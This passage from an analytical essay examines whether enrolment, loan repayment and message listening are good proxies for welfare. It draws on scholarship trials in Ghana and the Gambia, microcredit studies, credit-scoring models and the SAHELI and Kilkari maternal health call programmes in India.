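Results from Ghana are more favourable to enrolment. *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2024) studied 2,064 young people who had earned places at senior high schools but had not enrolled, nearly all because of the cost. A lottery gave 682 of them full scholarships. The scholarships raised the share who completed senior high school from 45% to 73%, and recipients scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on a practical test of mathematics and reading.

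These pupils had already passed an entrance exam but could not afford to enrol. The Cambodian formula selected children who were likely to leave school, regardless of the reason or how well prepared they were. This difference may explain why the programme for these pupils produced learning and the Cambodian one apparently did not.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks. In *The Impact of Free Secondary Education* (2019), an earlier version of the Ghana study, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer questioned whether the studies that found no learning were large enough to detect it. A rough calculation supports them. Ghana's scholarships added 1.26 years of schooling on average and raised test scores by about 0.125 standard deviations per extra year. Cambodia's lower-secondary scholarships had added only 0.24 years after 18 months, which at Ghana's rate would raise scores by 0.03 standard deviations.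 Filmer and Schady's estimate for mathematics had a margin of error of 0.12 either way, so they could not have distinguished such a gain from zero. Detecting it reliably would have required more than 30 times as many children.

The early Cambodian result therefore rules out a large average gain but does not show that students learned nothing from the extra schooling. The contrast between merit and poverty scholarships is stronger evidence that enrolment can be a misleading measure of learning, because the two groups' cognitive scores differed by more than chance would readily explain.

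The Ghana researchers followed participants for 15 years. By 2023, women with scholarships earned about 30% more than women without them, and many more had government jobs, typically as teachers or nurses. Men had no clear gain in earnings. Government jobs are scarce in Ghana, so a woman who gets one may have displaced another applicant. Part of the gain to recipients could then be matched by a loss to people outside the study, who also count towards community welfare.

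Innovations for Poverty Action's *Returns to Secondary Schooling in Ghana* reports that 2.2% of the children of women who received secondary school scholarships died before the age of three, compared with 4% of the children of other women in the study. The scholarship recipients' children also had better cognitive scores at ages five and seven. Duflo, Dupas and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education*, attribute these gains mainly to mothers' knowledge and skills, and calculate that the effect on survival alone makes the scholarships highly cost-effective.

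The scholarships did not improve recipients' satisfaction with their own lives, though the study did not find that recipients were less satisfied than others. Disappointment may have offset other benefits. At the start, 70% of the students expected a government job by age 25 if they finished senior high school, but only 6% of those who finished had one by 26. A survey that measured only life satisfaction would have missed the lives saved in the next generation.

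Scholarship pupils usually made up less than 1% of their year group in Ghana, so the trial could not test what happens when schools fill up. The Gambia provides better evidence on this. From 2001 to 2004, the government removed fees for girls in public secondary schools, region by region. *Financial Constraints and Girls' Secondary Education* (Blimpo, Gajigo and Pugatch, 2016) compared regions that removed fees early with those that did so later. The number of girls taking the final school exam rose by 55%, and their average score in English and mathematics did not fall. The estimate was a rise of 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

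Stable scores are encouraging here because a wider group of girls was taking the exam. The number of girls taking it rose by 55%, so about a third of them were additional. If the other girls did as well as before, the additional girls must have done about as well as them. In poorer districts, more of the candidates were over 20, which often means their schooling had been interrupted. But the study compared only five regions, and its exam data could not cover girls who enrolled and left before the end.

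### When enrolment is a usable proxy

Enrolment is most useful where cost keeps out children who are ready for the lessons. In Ghana, an entrance exam gave good evidence that pupils were ready, and a survey of why they had not enrolled gave good evidence that cost was the obstacle. Other programmes can collect similar evidence before they start by giving out-of-school children a short test and asking their families what stops them from attending. If many cannot follow the lessons, the programme should pay for teaching at their level as well as for their attendance. However, readiness does not guarantee that children will benefit. In Cambodia, poor children with high scores did not clearly gain from scholarships awarded for poverty.

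The right measure of a school subsidy is the number of additional pupils who attend because of it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that making senior high school free for everyone in Ghana could mean paying for about seven years of schooling for each additional year attended, because most of the money would go to families who already pay. A programme that counted every subsidized pupil as a success would greatly overstate its effect, even if all of them learned.

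Enrolment figures are also useful only if schools report them honestly. The Gambian ministry paid schools for each girl enrolled, which gave them a reason to report girls who were not there. Blimpo and colleagues therefore relied mainly on exam records from an independent body.

Enrolment is a poor basis for choosing between two methods of awarding scholarships, because children may learn less under the one that raises enrolment more. To choose between them, evaluators need to test the children each method would select, including those who have since left school, and compare their results with those of similar children who were not offered a scholarship.

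## Loan uptake, repayment and household welfare

Microcredit lenders make small loans to poor people whom banks usually turn away because they have no collateral or credit history. The practice started in Bangladeshi villages in the 1970s. By 2015 lenders had more than 200 million clients, according to *Where Credit Is Due* (2015), a bulletin from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. Lenders and donors commonly took the number of borrowers a lender reached and the share who repaid as signs of success.

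There were sensible reasons to trust loan uptake and repayment as signs of household welfare. A woman who keeps borrowing at 24% a year presumably thinks the loans are worth the price. When she repays, the lender can lend the same money to somebody else without asking a donor for more. Morduch and Ogden (2024), in *What Win-Win Lost*, trace the industry to the belief that lenders could and should profit while serving poor customers. Anyone who held that belief could take a healthy loan book as evidence that the clients were doing well too.

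But uptake shows only that people expected a loan to help, and repayment figures don't show where the money came from. Suppose a woman borrows $100 to stock a market stall, sells the stock for $90 and owes $110. She can cover the $20 shortfall by selling a goat, borrowing from a second lender or eating less for a month. Her lender will record full repayment, as it would for a neighbour who doubled her money. In Hyderabad, India, 30% of borrowers told researchers they had used part of a loan to repay other loans. This may have helped them if the old debt cost more than the new one, but a repayment rate doesn't show whether borrowers are switching to cheaper loans or getting deeper into debt.

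In a trial in the Indian state of West Bengal, some borrowers had to start repaying two weeks after they received their loans, while others had two months' grace. Three years later, monthly incomes were 20% higher in the group with the grace period, but these borrowers had been more than three times as likely to default in the short run. One plausible reason is that someone who owes an instalment in two weeks needs an investment that pays at once, such as vegetables to resell, and can't wait for a sewing machine to earn back its cost. A lender that chose between the two contracts by repayment rate would have picked the one that left its clients with lower incomes.

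### The six trials of 2015

In 2015 an economics journal published six randomized trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Together they followed more than 37,000 people for one to four years, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Microcredit does not live up to promise of transforming lives* (2015). The Bosnian trial randomized which applicants got loans, and the other five randomized which neighbourhoods or villages got access to a lender.

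Demand was lower than the lenders had forecast. In the four countries where they offered loans to the general eligible population, uptake ranged from 13% in Morocco to 31% in Ethiopia. Low uptake makes effects hard to detect in a household survey. If loans raised borrowers' incomes by 10% and 13% of households borrowed, average income in the village would rise by only 1.3%.

The table gives the main results as J-PAL reports them. Mongolia has two rows because its trial compared loans to individuals with loans to groups whose members were liable for one another's debts.

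| Trial | Repayment | Business | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 46% ever late, 26% written off | More people owned one | No clear change in income |
| Ethiopia | 5% default (lender's general record) | Some expansion | Half a month more food insecurity |
| India | 49% ever late | More investment, no overall rise in profit | No change in total consumption |
| Mexico | 10% ever late, 1% default | Higher sales and costs, same profit | Same income, less depression |
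| Mongolia, individual loans | 5% ever late | No rise in ownership | No rise in consumption |
| Mongolia, group loans | 9% ever late | More women owned one | More food and total consumption |
| Morocco | No data | Higher sales and profit | No change in total income |

The countries differ so much that comparing their repayment rates can't prove anything, but the two Mongolian rows come from a single trial and can be compared with each other. Repayment was similar under both kinds of loan, but only the group loans raised consumption, so a lender looking only at repayment would have had no reason to prefer group loans.

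None of the trials found a significant effect on average household income. The researchers' joint introduction reported no clear evidence of "reductions in poverty or substantial improvements in living standards". Esther Duflo, who worked on the Indian and Moroccan trials, said that the loans help but that the changes are not transformative.

The Moroccan result shows that income is an imperfect measure too. Borrowers earned more from their businesses but did less casual wage work, so their total income stayed the same. Casual work is often unpleasant and unreliable, so people who can earn as much on their own farms may well be better off. An evaluator would have overstated the benefit by measuring only business profit, and might have missed it by measuring only total income.

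Morduch (2020), in *Why the Microcredit RCTs Failed to Answer the Biggest Questions*, accepts that each trial is informative about its own setting but argues that together they reveal less about microcredit as a whole than people hoped. His concern about coverage is fair. The Bosnian trial, for example, studied applicants whom the lender considered marginal, so its results may not apply to regular clients.

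### Pooling the results

Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, combined the six trials with an earlier one from the Philippines. Estimates from different countries vary partly because credit works differently in different places and partly because of chance in who ended up in each sample. Meager's method moves each estimate towards the overall average, and it moves the noisiest ones furthest. In the simplest case:

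revised estimate = average + s × (trial's own estimate − average)

Here s is the share of the variation between trials that is real. Suppose the average gain in monthly profit is $10 and the gain in one country's trial is $30. If 40% of the variation is real, the revised estimate for that country is 10 + 0.4 × 20, or $18.

Meager found that about 60% of the variation between the microcredit trials was noise, so the effects differed less between countries than they had seemed to. Meager's summary for VoxDev, *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019), puts the typical effect at about 7% of the comparison group's average. The estimates suggest a benefit for every outcome, including profit and consumption, but there is a reasonable chance that the true effects are zero. Households without business experience often gained nothing, while those that already had it gained more on average,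 though by amounts that were harder to predict.

An average can hide losses for some households. *Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects* (Meager, 2022) therefore compared the full distribution of household profits with and without access to credit. It found no difference from the 5th to the 75th percentile, estimated precisely, and large but uncertain effects at the top. This suggests that losses were not widespread. It does not prove that nobody lost, because the distribution would look the same if one household's profit fell by $20 and another's rose to take its place in the ranking.

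### The repayment crisis in Andhra Pradesh

In October 2010, loan repayment collapsed in Andhra Pradesh, the Indian state whose capital was then Hyderabad. Five of India's biggest microcredit lenders operated there alongside a large government-backed programme of lending groups. CGAP's *Andhra Pradesh 2010* (2010), a briefing from a policy organisation that works on finance for the poor, describes a rapid spread of credit, heavy debts and growth that outran the lenders' internal controls. The New York Times' *India Microcredit Sector Faces Collapse From Defaults* (2010) cites growing reports of suicides among people who could not repay. That November, Center for Global Development's *India Dispatch* (2010) described an industry conference in Delhi where nobody disputed that some lenders or their agents had harassed people for repayment.

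The state government responded with an ordinance to restrain the lenders. Almost all borrowers in the state then stopped repaying, with encouragement from politicians, according to a press report on the Indian website Karmayog. Banks had about $4 billion tied up in the industry. FinDev Gateway's *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (2011) reports that some non-payers were willing to pay but loan officers no longer visited them, others were waiting for the government to clarify the rules, and others saw a chance to default.

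These families' businesses can't all have failed in the same month. Their repayments had depended on regular visits from loan officers and on the belief that they had to pay, and both changed at once. Steele's account of Goodhart's law fits this case well, because the regular repayment was real but depended on institutions. Repayment rates before and after the collapse are therefore poor evidence of whether the loans were good.

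Better evidence comes from what happened when lenders cut back. Breza and Kinnan (2021), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, combined district records from 25 lenders with a national household survey. Where the supply of credit shrank, casual daily wages, household wage earnings and consumption all fell. Breza and Kinnan suggest that people spent less in local shops and that businesses invested less. If so, part of the loss fell on labourers who had never borrowed, whose welfare would not appear in any lender's accounts. However, withdrawing credit suddenly may do more harm than introducing it gradually did good.

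Both sides were partly right about the crisis. Mader (2013) blames lenders that "pursued reckless growth at all costs" and a "blundering" state government.

### More choice and little average harm

J-PAL defends microcredit on the grounds that it gave people more freedom in how they earned and spent money and did no widespread harm. In Mexico, loans helped women avoid selling assets to pay debts, and borrowers had slightly more say in household decisions. In Morocco, people could give up some casual labour. These benefits matter a lot under the capabilities approach. Four of the trials also found little sign that access to one lender led people to borrow more elsewhere, which is a common fear about debt.

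The defence is convincing about average effects, but less convincing as a claim about everyone. In Ethiopia, households in villages with access to credit reported about 1.8 months of food insecurity, compared with 1.3 months elsewhere. In Bosnia, school attendance among 16- to 19-year-olds fell by 9 percentage points in households that were offered a loan. In Morocco, profits rose at larger businesses and fell at smaller ones. The Hyderabad trial also tested the arrival of one more lender, not the effect of several lenders competing to grow across a whole state.

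These findings count more against microcredit when donors pay for it. If a lender covers its own costs and its clients choose freely, modest benefits may be enough to justify the business, but a donor has to consider what else the money could do. Duflo concluded that the changes were too small to justify charitable donations to the standard microcredit model, though the loans could still attract investors who wanted a profit and some social benefit.

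### Scoring applicants by profit or by benefit

Many lenders now use machine learning to decide who gets a loan. The usual credit score predicts repayment, as a stand-in for the lender's profit. Suppose a lender offers a loan of size L at interest rate r, and an applicant has a probability p of repaying in full and otherwise repays nothing. Ignoring running costs:

expected profit = p × (1 + r) × L − L

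benefit to the borrower = expected welfare with the loan − expected welfare without it

In this example, a lender offers $15 for one month at 20% interest and breaks even if the probability of repayment, p, is 1/1.2, or about 83%. Two people apply. A salaried clerk wants to buy a shirt before payday, and a casual labourer needs medicine for a child. The last column gives the dollar value of each loan's benefit after the cost of repaying it.

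| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 95% | $2.10 | $1 |
| Labourer | 80% | −$0.60 | $10 |

A lender using a profit score approves the clerk and rejects the labourer, while one using a benefit score puts the labourer first. The two scores can also agree, since a trader with a good use for the money may be likely both to repay and to gain. Lenders' own records can't show whether profit and benefit go together among real applicants. A lender knows whether each client repaid, but not how that client would have fared without the loan. For people it rejects, it knows neither whether they would have repaid nor how they fared.

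### Digital loans in Nigeria

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Nigeria with a lender whose app scores applicants from data on their smartphones. The trial produced the missing information by overriding the credit score. Loans are usually due after 28 days, at monthly interest of 15 to 22%. A borrower who defaults pays no late fee but can't borrow from the company again.

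The trial included 46,937 new applicants. The company approved a random half regardless of their score, unless it suspected fraud, and the other half had to reach the usual threshold. The researchers also randomized the maximum first loan, from about $2.75 to $35.75. They interviewed 1,618 people by phone about three months later.

Automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations among applicants whose scores would normally have disqualified them. Most of the improvement was a fall in depressive symptoms. The trial detected no change in income, spending, ability to cope with shocks or women's economic empowerment. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports that the results rule out large effects on these measures in either direction.

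The result is striking because critics had called such loans predatory, and 23% of the borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once. Yet 94% said they did not regret borrowing. One explanation for the result is that a little cash at a bad moment prevents a lot of worry. J-PAL's *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria* also suggests that approval may have helped people get through shocks without selling assets. Earlier studies in Kenya and Malawi, which compared applicants on either side of the cutoff score for approval, also found some benefits.

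Another possible explanation is that rejection lowered the spirits of low-scoring applicants in the comparison group, most of whom had been turned down. Larger loans had no further effect on well-being, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that a small sum is enough. The respondents may also have been unusual, since only about 3% of the people in the trial contributed to the main results. Three months is too short to show what happens to someone who borrows at these rates for years.

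### A credit score that includes welfare

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) used the Nigerian data to design a score that takes account of both profit and benefit. One model predicts profit from an applicant's existing credit score, and another predicts how much a loan would change the applicant's well-being. The lender approves an applicant if:

(1 − α) × predicted profit + α × predicted gain in well-being ≥ 0

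The lender chooses α, a number from 0 (only profit counts) to 1 (only well-being counts). In the example of the clerk and the labourer, with both quantities in dollars, the labourer gets the loan once α reaches about 0.06. But well-being is not measured in dollars, so a given α has no meaning until somebody decides how many units of well-being are equivalent to a unit of profit. Choosing α is partly a choice about how much weight to give the welfare of the company's owners relative to that of its customers.

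Predicted profit rose with credit score, but the clear gains in well-being were among people with low scores. In a simulation, giving up 0.1% of profit raised average well-being by 11%, and giving up 1% raised it by about 61%. If this is right, even a lender that cares mostly about profit could do its customers a lot of good at little cost.

The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the paper estimates that average well-being under the profit-maximizing rule is below zero, and an 11% improvement on a small loss can still leave a loss. The estimates for high scorers are also weak. Most of these applicants could borrow whether or not they were in the automatic-approval group, so there was little difference in borrowing between the groups to compare. The trial provides much stronger evidence that some rejected applicants would benefit from a loan than that some approved applicants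 would not.

The paper also treats three months of subjective well-being as welfare, but this is another proxy. A lender that trained a model on it might favour people who feel better for a short time after getting a loan but are in debt a year later.

### Lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia

In *Profits and Social Impacts*, a larger comparison across three countries, Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026) looked for the same conflict using data from lenders that had approved some applicants at random. They trained models to predict the profit from each applicant and calculated what would have happened if each lender had approved only the most profitable third.

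Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study, reports that two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin on loans, by 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 in the Philippines. In Bosnia the models could not reliably identify the profitable applicants. The new rule would also have reduced access to loans by excluding more women and more people on low incomes.

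Athey and colleagues then tested a rule that protects poorer applicants. They divided applicants into five income bands and approved the most profitable third within each. The rule roughly halved the gain in South Africa, to 3.6 points, and reduced it to 5.5 points in the Philippines. Lenders can therefore keep serving poor people and still profit from machine learning, though they gain less.

Lenders with a social aim also have to get their staff to act on it. Karlan, Osman and Zinman studied two banks in the Philippines that added a measure of poverty to their loan forms. Training loan officers in the measure's purpose did not bring in more poor applicants. The researchers suggest including social outcomes directly in staff evaluations, or keeping social work separate from the main business. The same two remedies follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay.

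Excluding a poor woman from a loan harms her only if the loan would have done her good, so the effect on income matters more than access. The study's results on income were inconclusive. Its central estimates were that lending based on predicted profit would raise borrowers' incomes by 18% in South Africa and 47% in the Philippines. If those figures were right, profit and income would rise together. But the standard errors were 31 and 37 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 79% rise in South Africa, and from a 26% fall to a 120% rise in the Philippines. Athey and colleagues draw no conclusion about income from these estimates.

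An older trial in South Africa suggests that such a rule might reject people who would benefit from a loan. A lender that charged about 200% annual interest relaxed its scoring criteria for randomly chosen applicants. J-PAL reports that access to these loans increased income and helped employees get through emergencies, such as illness in the family, without losing their jobs. The lender might have rejected these borrowers under its usual criteria, but the trial did not establish whether more profitable applicants would have gained less.

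## Phone messages for mothers in India

Lenders seldom find out whether a loan improved a borrower's life. The team behind SAHELI, the software that chose which mothers ARMMAN's health workers would call, also started without health data, but ran trials to collect some.

A programme called mMitra sends the recorded messages every week to women in and around Mumbai, Pune and Nashik, from pregnancy until the baby's first birthday. According to Verma and colleagues, about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months. In a live call, a health worker encourages a woman to keep listening and helps with practical problems, such as unreliable access to a phone.

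### How the software chose whom to call

SAHELI treated the choice as a restless bandit problem. Bandit problems are named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines, and involve a gambler with few coins who must decide which machines to play. Here, the mothers correspond to the machines and the calls to the coins.

Each week, a mother counts as either engaging (s = 1) or not engaging (s = 0) under ARMMAN's 30-second rule. The reward is R(s) = s, or one point for each engaging mother. Health workers can make at most K calls a week. The aim is to maximize the total reward over time, with later weeks counting slightly less.

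The software also needs four transition probabilities for each mother. These are her chances of engaging next week, with and without a call, if she is engaging now and if she is not.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of women is computationally impractical, so SAHELI used a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. In this method, the planner receives an imaginary reward, in points, for each week in which nobody rings a particular mother. If the reward is tiny, a useful call is still worth making, but if it is large, the planner does better not to ring her. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) defines her Whittle index as the smallest reward that makes ringing her and not ringing her equally good. The index therefore measures how much a call to her is worth. Each week the software ranks the mothers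 by index, and health workers ring the top K.

The index is easy to calculate if a call makes no difference to mothers who are already engaging. For a mother who is not engaging, let p be her chance of engaging next week without a call and q her chance with one. Let r be the chance that she stays engaging from one week to the next once she has started, and β the value of a point next week relative to a point now. Then:

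index = β × (q − p) ÷ (1 − β × (r − p))

The difference q − p is the call's effect next week, and the division accounts for how long that effect is likely to last. Suppose β is 0.9, r is 80%, and two mothers have stopped listening. Priya is healthy and has had an easy pregnancy. Sunita has severe anaemia and shares a phone with her husband, who is out all day.

| Mother | Chance of engaging without a call | Chance with a call | Index |
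|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 50% | 0.97 |
| Sunita | 10% | 20% | 0.24 |

If there is time for only one call, the health worker rings Priya.

The index does improve on simpler rules. Suppose a third mother, Kavita, has a 40% chance of engaging without a call and an 80% chance with one. A call raises her chance by 40 percentage points, as it does for Priya, but her index is only 0.56 because she would probably resume soon without one. A rule based only on the next week would rank the two equally. In simulations, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, found that such a rule can do worse than choosing at random when some mothers who lapse return by themselves and others stay away.

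But the index does not account for Sunita's anaemia. The index is proportional to the reward, so Sunita would rank first if each week of her listening had a welfare weight more than four times Priya's, but SAHELI gave every mother a weight of 1. ARMMAN records each woman's age, education, income, stage of pregnancy and number of children when she registers. The software used these details to predict her response to a call, not to judge how much she needed the messages. Ringing Priya could still be right if recorded messages do little for severe anaemia, but SAHELI had no data on their effect.

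*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) criticizes the usual assumption that the right reward is already known. It proposes that public health experts state their goals for the whole population and an algorithm work out rewards that fit them. This would give the experts more control over the weights, though the mothers would still have no say.

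### Training the model on listening itself

Few women had ever received a call, so there was little data on how an individual woman would respond. Mate and colleagues grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by listening pattern and pooled the data within each cluster. They then used registration details to assign each new woman to a cluster. A later version used a neural network to predict the four probabilities directly from those details.

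The engineers first trained this network for accuracy, which gives equal weight to every mother, including the many who will never be near the top of the call list. Their later method, decision-focused learning, scores the network by how much listening its call list would produce, which the engineers estimate from past records.

This is hard to do because a mother is either on the list or off it. A slight change in a prediction usually leaves the list the same, so the training process gets no information about whether the change was an improvement. Wang and colleagues solved this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one during training. A woman close to the cut-off counts as partly selected, so a slight change in a prediction slightly changes the score.

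In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues compared the two methods in the field. The decision-focused model was less accurate overall, with an average error of 0.31 in its predicted probabilities, against 0.25 for the model trained for accuracy. But 41% of its top choices of women to ring belonged at the top of the list, judged by how the women later behaved, compared with 22% for the other model.

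Decision-focused learning also fits the model more closely to the proxy. If ARMMAN decided to give extra weight to dangerous pregnancies, it could change the reward and keep using a model that predicted everyone's listening well. A decision-focused model is accurate mainly about the women who matter most for total listening. Its predictions for Sunita may be poor because the old reward put her low on the list, so the engineers would have to retrain it. This makes it harder to change the objective later, which matters little if listening is the right objective.

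### Two trials of listening

The first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups. In the first group, health workers rang women chosen by the restless bandit. In the second, they rang women in order of enrolment, the kind of simple rule charities often use. Each of these two groups received about 225 calls a week for seven weeks. Women in the third group received calls only if they asked for them.

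The second trial, in 2022, randomly assigned 9,000 women to the decision-focused model, the model trained for accuracy, or no calls. Each model selected 300 women a week for calls over six weeks, and the researchers tracked listening for another four weeks.

Both trials measured "engagement drops". For each week, the researchers calculated how far the number of women engaging had fallen since the start, then summed these figures. The table compares each method with making no calls. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect.

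| Trial and method | Drops prevented | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, restless bandit | 622 | 32% | 0.044 |
| 2021, order of enrolment | 101 | 5% | 0.74 |
| 2022, decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| 2022, trained for accuracy | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

These are good results for a charity with few health workers. The evidence that choosing mothers with the software worked better than following the enrolment list is weaker than it looks in the table, because a direct comparison between those two groups gave a p-value of 0.098. The model trained for accuracy also resembled the one that succeeded in 2021, yet its effect in 2022 was indistinguishable from zero. The groups were smaller in 2022, so this may be due to chance.

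The software was selecting women who would be easy to persuade. In the first week of the 2021 trial, it chose only from four groups of women with a high predicted chance of engaging after a call, while the enrolment list included women from 20 groups. The gain per call was modest, at about 0.4 extra weeks of engagement in 2021 and 0.3 in 2022, calculated by dividing the drops prevented by the number of calls.

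### From listening to health

A week of engagement may involve only half a minute of audio, so its value depends on what a mother does with the information. Dasgupta, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, studied whether the calls affected health knowledge and practices among women who had enrolled in late 2022. A call added an average of 7.4 seconds of listening to each of the next 12 messages, or about a minute and a half in total. The researchers then surveyed women with little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. Only 3,376 of the 6,448 women they rang picked up.

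The survey found no conclusive benefit. The researchers also looked at 218 women whose listening had risen relative to others' after the call, and compared them with similar women in the comparison group. The 218 women had a higher combined score, but the p-value was 0.13. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because women who start listening more may already be more interested in health.

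The team published this result, rewrote the questions and tried again. *Beyond Listenership* reports the new trial, which involved 34,453 women who had registered in late 2023. The researchers randomly divided the women into a call group and a comparison group, and the software selected 4,495 women from each. Health workers rang only the selected women in the call group, so the researchers could compare them with the selected women in the comparison group. The survey interviewers did not know which group each woman belonged to.

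The main results come from the first two of three cohorts. *Beyond Listenership* describes all three differences below as statistically significant, although the p-value for iron is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Survey answer | Comparison group | Call group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
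| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

If the calcium result is real, about six more women in every hundred were taking the supplement, which would be a worthwhile benefit from a phone call. But the paper's tables list 22 survey questions, and the paper mentions no correction for testing so many. Even if the calls had no effect on any of the answers, and the answers were independent, there would be a 30% chance of two or more p-values below 0.05. A standard correction for 22 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the results meets that threshold. Correcting for only the two questions about supplements after delivery would require a p-value below 0.025, which the calcium result also doesn't meet.

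The birth-weight result has the lowest p-value but is the hardest to interpret. The paper treats it as a sign that mothers had kept track of their babies' health. Yet 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight, and the survey marked an answer correct only if the weight was at least 2.5 kg, the usual cut-off for low birth weight. A mother who correctly remembered a weight of 2.3 kg therefore scored zero. The difference may mean that babies in the call group were heavier, which would matter far more than better recall. But women in the two groups reported taking similar amounts of iron and calcium during pregnancy, so the survey shows no obvious reason why babies in the call group would be heavier.

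The third cohort showed no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that its members were already listening more, so additional listening taught them little. This is plausible because the messages repeat important advice, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and the same pattern would appear if the earlier differences were due to chance. If they are right, the reward has another flaw, because it gives an extra week of listening the same value however much a woman has already heard.

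Another problem is that the call group included only the 3,469 women who answered the health worker, while the comparison group included everyone the software selected. Women who answer such calls may be easier to reach and more careful about their health. The researchers matched women with similar Whittle indices, but the index does not record whether a woman would have answered. Limiting both groups to women who answered the survey probably removed some of this bias, but perhaps not all.

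After the researchers excluded women who had given birth before the calls, 701 women in the call group and 850 in the comparison group completed the survey, a little under half of those eligible in each group. The similar response rates are reassuring, but the kinds of women who responded may still have differed between the groups.

The trial also can't separate the effect of listening to the messages from that of the call itself. A woman who speaks to a health worker may take calcium because of the conversation, or may later give an interviewer the answer she thinks the programme's staff want. Women in the call group listened more, according to the phone logs, but similar shares of the two groups said they listened regularly (73% and 71%). Women in the call group were also no better at naming the pill that prevents anaemia. Verma and colleagues write that the study "confirmed" that greater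 engagement improves health behaviour, which is too strong. The study provides some evidence that the calls helped, but it doesn't establish how.

### Kilkari

Kilkari, a larger programme from India's health ministry, offers a better test of whether hearing messages changes behaviour. It sends up to 72 weekly recorded calls to pregnant women and new mothers, and had reached more than 10 million of them by 2019. For *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 women in the state of Madhya Pradesh to receive the messages or not, and interviewed 4,423 of them about a year after they gave birth.

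Listening was good by the programme's own measure. About 65% of women assigned to the messages heard at least half the total content of the calls they answered. The table shows the results for their health practices.

| Outcome | No messages | Kilkari | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive breastfeeding for six months | 10.4% | 10.8% | 0.64 |
| Breastfeeding immediately after birth | 71.7% | 68.3% | 0.027 |
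| Use of reversible contraception since birth | 30.0% | 33.7% | 0.007 |
| Sterilization of either partner since birth | 14.9% | 12.9% | 0.016 |
| Current use of any family planning | 69.7% | 69.1% | 0.41 |
| Vaccinations due at 10 weeks | 72.0% | 74.8% | 0.048 |
| Full immunization at 12 months | 40.5% | 41.7% | 0.53 |

The trial's main outcome, exclusive breastfeeding, did not detectably change, and interviews with families helped explain why. The rise in reversible contraception is more convincing than the other gains because the researchers had named it as a secondary outcome in their published protocol. They tested dozens of other outcomes, so the vaccination result and the apparent fall in immediate breastfeeding could both be due to chance.

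Even the contraception result is mixed. Total use of family planning stayed the same, so some couples apparently chose condoms or pills instead of sterilization. A count of contraceptive users can't show whether this helped them, because it may be good for a couple who want to keep the option of another child but worse for a couple who want no more children and need a reliable method.

Phone records also cannot identify who answered a call, and about half the women in the trial shared their phones. LeFevre and colleagues suggest that husbands who heard the messages may account for some of the increase in condom use. If so, a log that assumes the mother was listening is sometimes wrong, but the calls it records are still useful.

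The listening figure also leaves out calls that never got through. During the study, 44% of the women changed their SIM cards and stopped receiving messages. Women who kept the same card tended to be better educated and better off. Calls to the poorest subscribers took an average of seven attempts before someone answered, compared with four for better-off subscribers. A low listening score may therefore reflect poor access to a phone more than a lack of interest.

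LeFevre, Mendiratta and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, estimate that Kilkari saved 13,842 lives across 13 states. The researchers predicted deaths with a model, based on changes in behaviour in the Madhya Pradesh trial, rather than counting them. They used only statistically significant changes, and list contraception, sterilization and 10-week vaccinations but not the fall in immediate breastfeeding, which was also significant. Selecting results in this way tends to overstate benefits, so the estimate is weak evidence that the messages saved lives.

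### A system to raise Kilkari listening

ARMMAN now runs Kilkari, and its researchers have designed a system called CHAHAK to increase listening. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (Lalan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how CHAHAK learns what time of day each subscriber is likely to answer and chooses who should receive an automated reminder or a home visit from a community health worker. Kilkari has no demographic data on its subscribers, so the system relies on call histories.

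The reward CHAHAK uses to choose reminders and visits is the amount of audio a subscriber plays each week. In a simulation with 4,000 subscribers, its choices added 49.6 hours of listening over eight weeks. That is 57% more than the 31.5 hours added by random choices, but it comes to about 45 seconds per subscriber. The paper says that such gains "directly translate to real-world impact" because listening improves health literacy and then health. The Kilkari trial gives less reason for confidence, since many of the practices covered by the messages did not change.

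A home visit also has benefits that this reward doesn't measure. A health worker who comes to encourage listening might notice that a woman has dangerously swollen feet and send her to a clinic. The visit would still count as a failure if the woman then played no more messages. Because each district has few health workers, sending them where they will raise listening most could mean fewer visits to women who need care.

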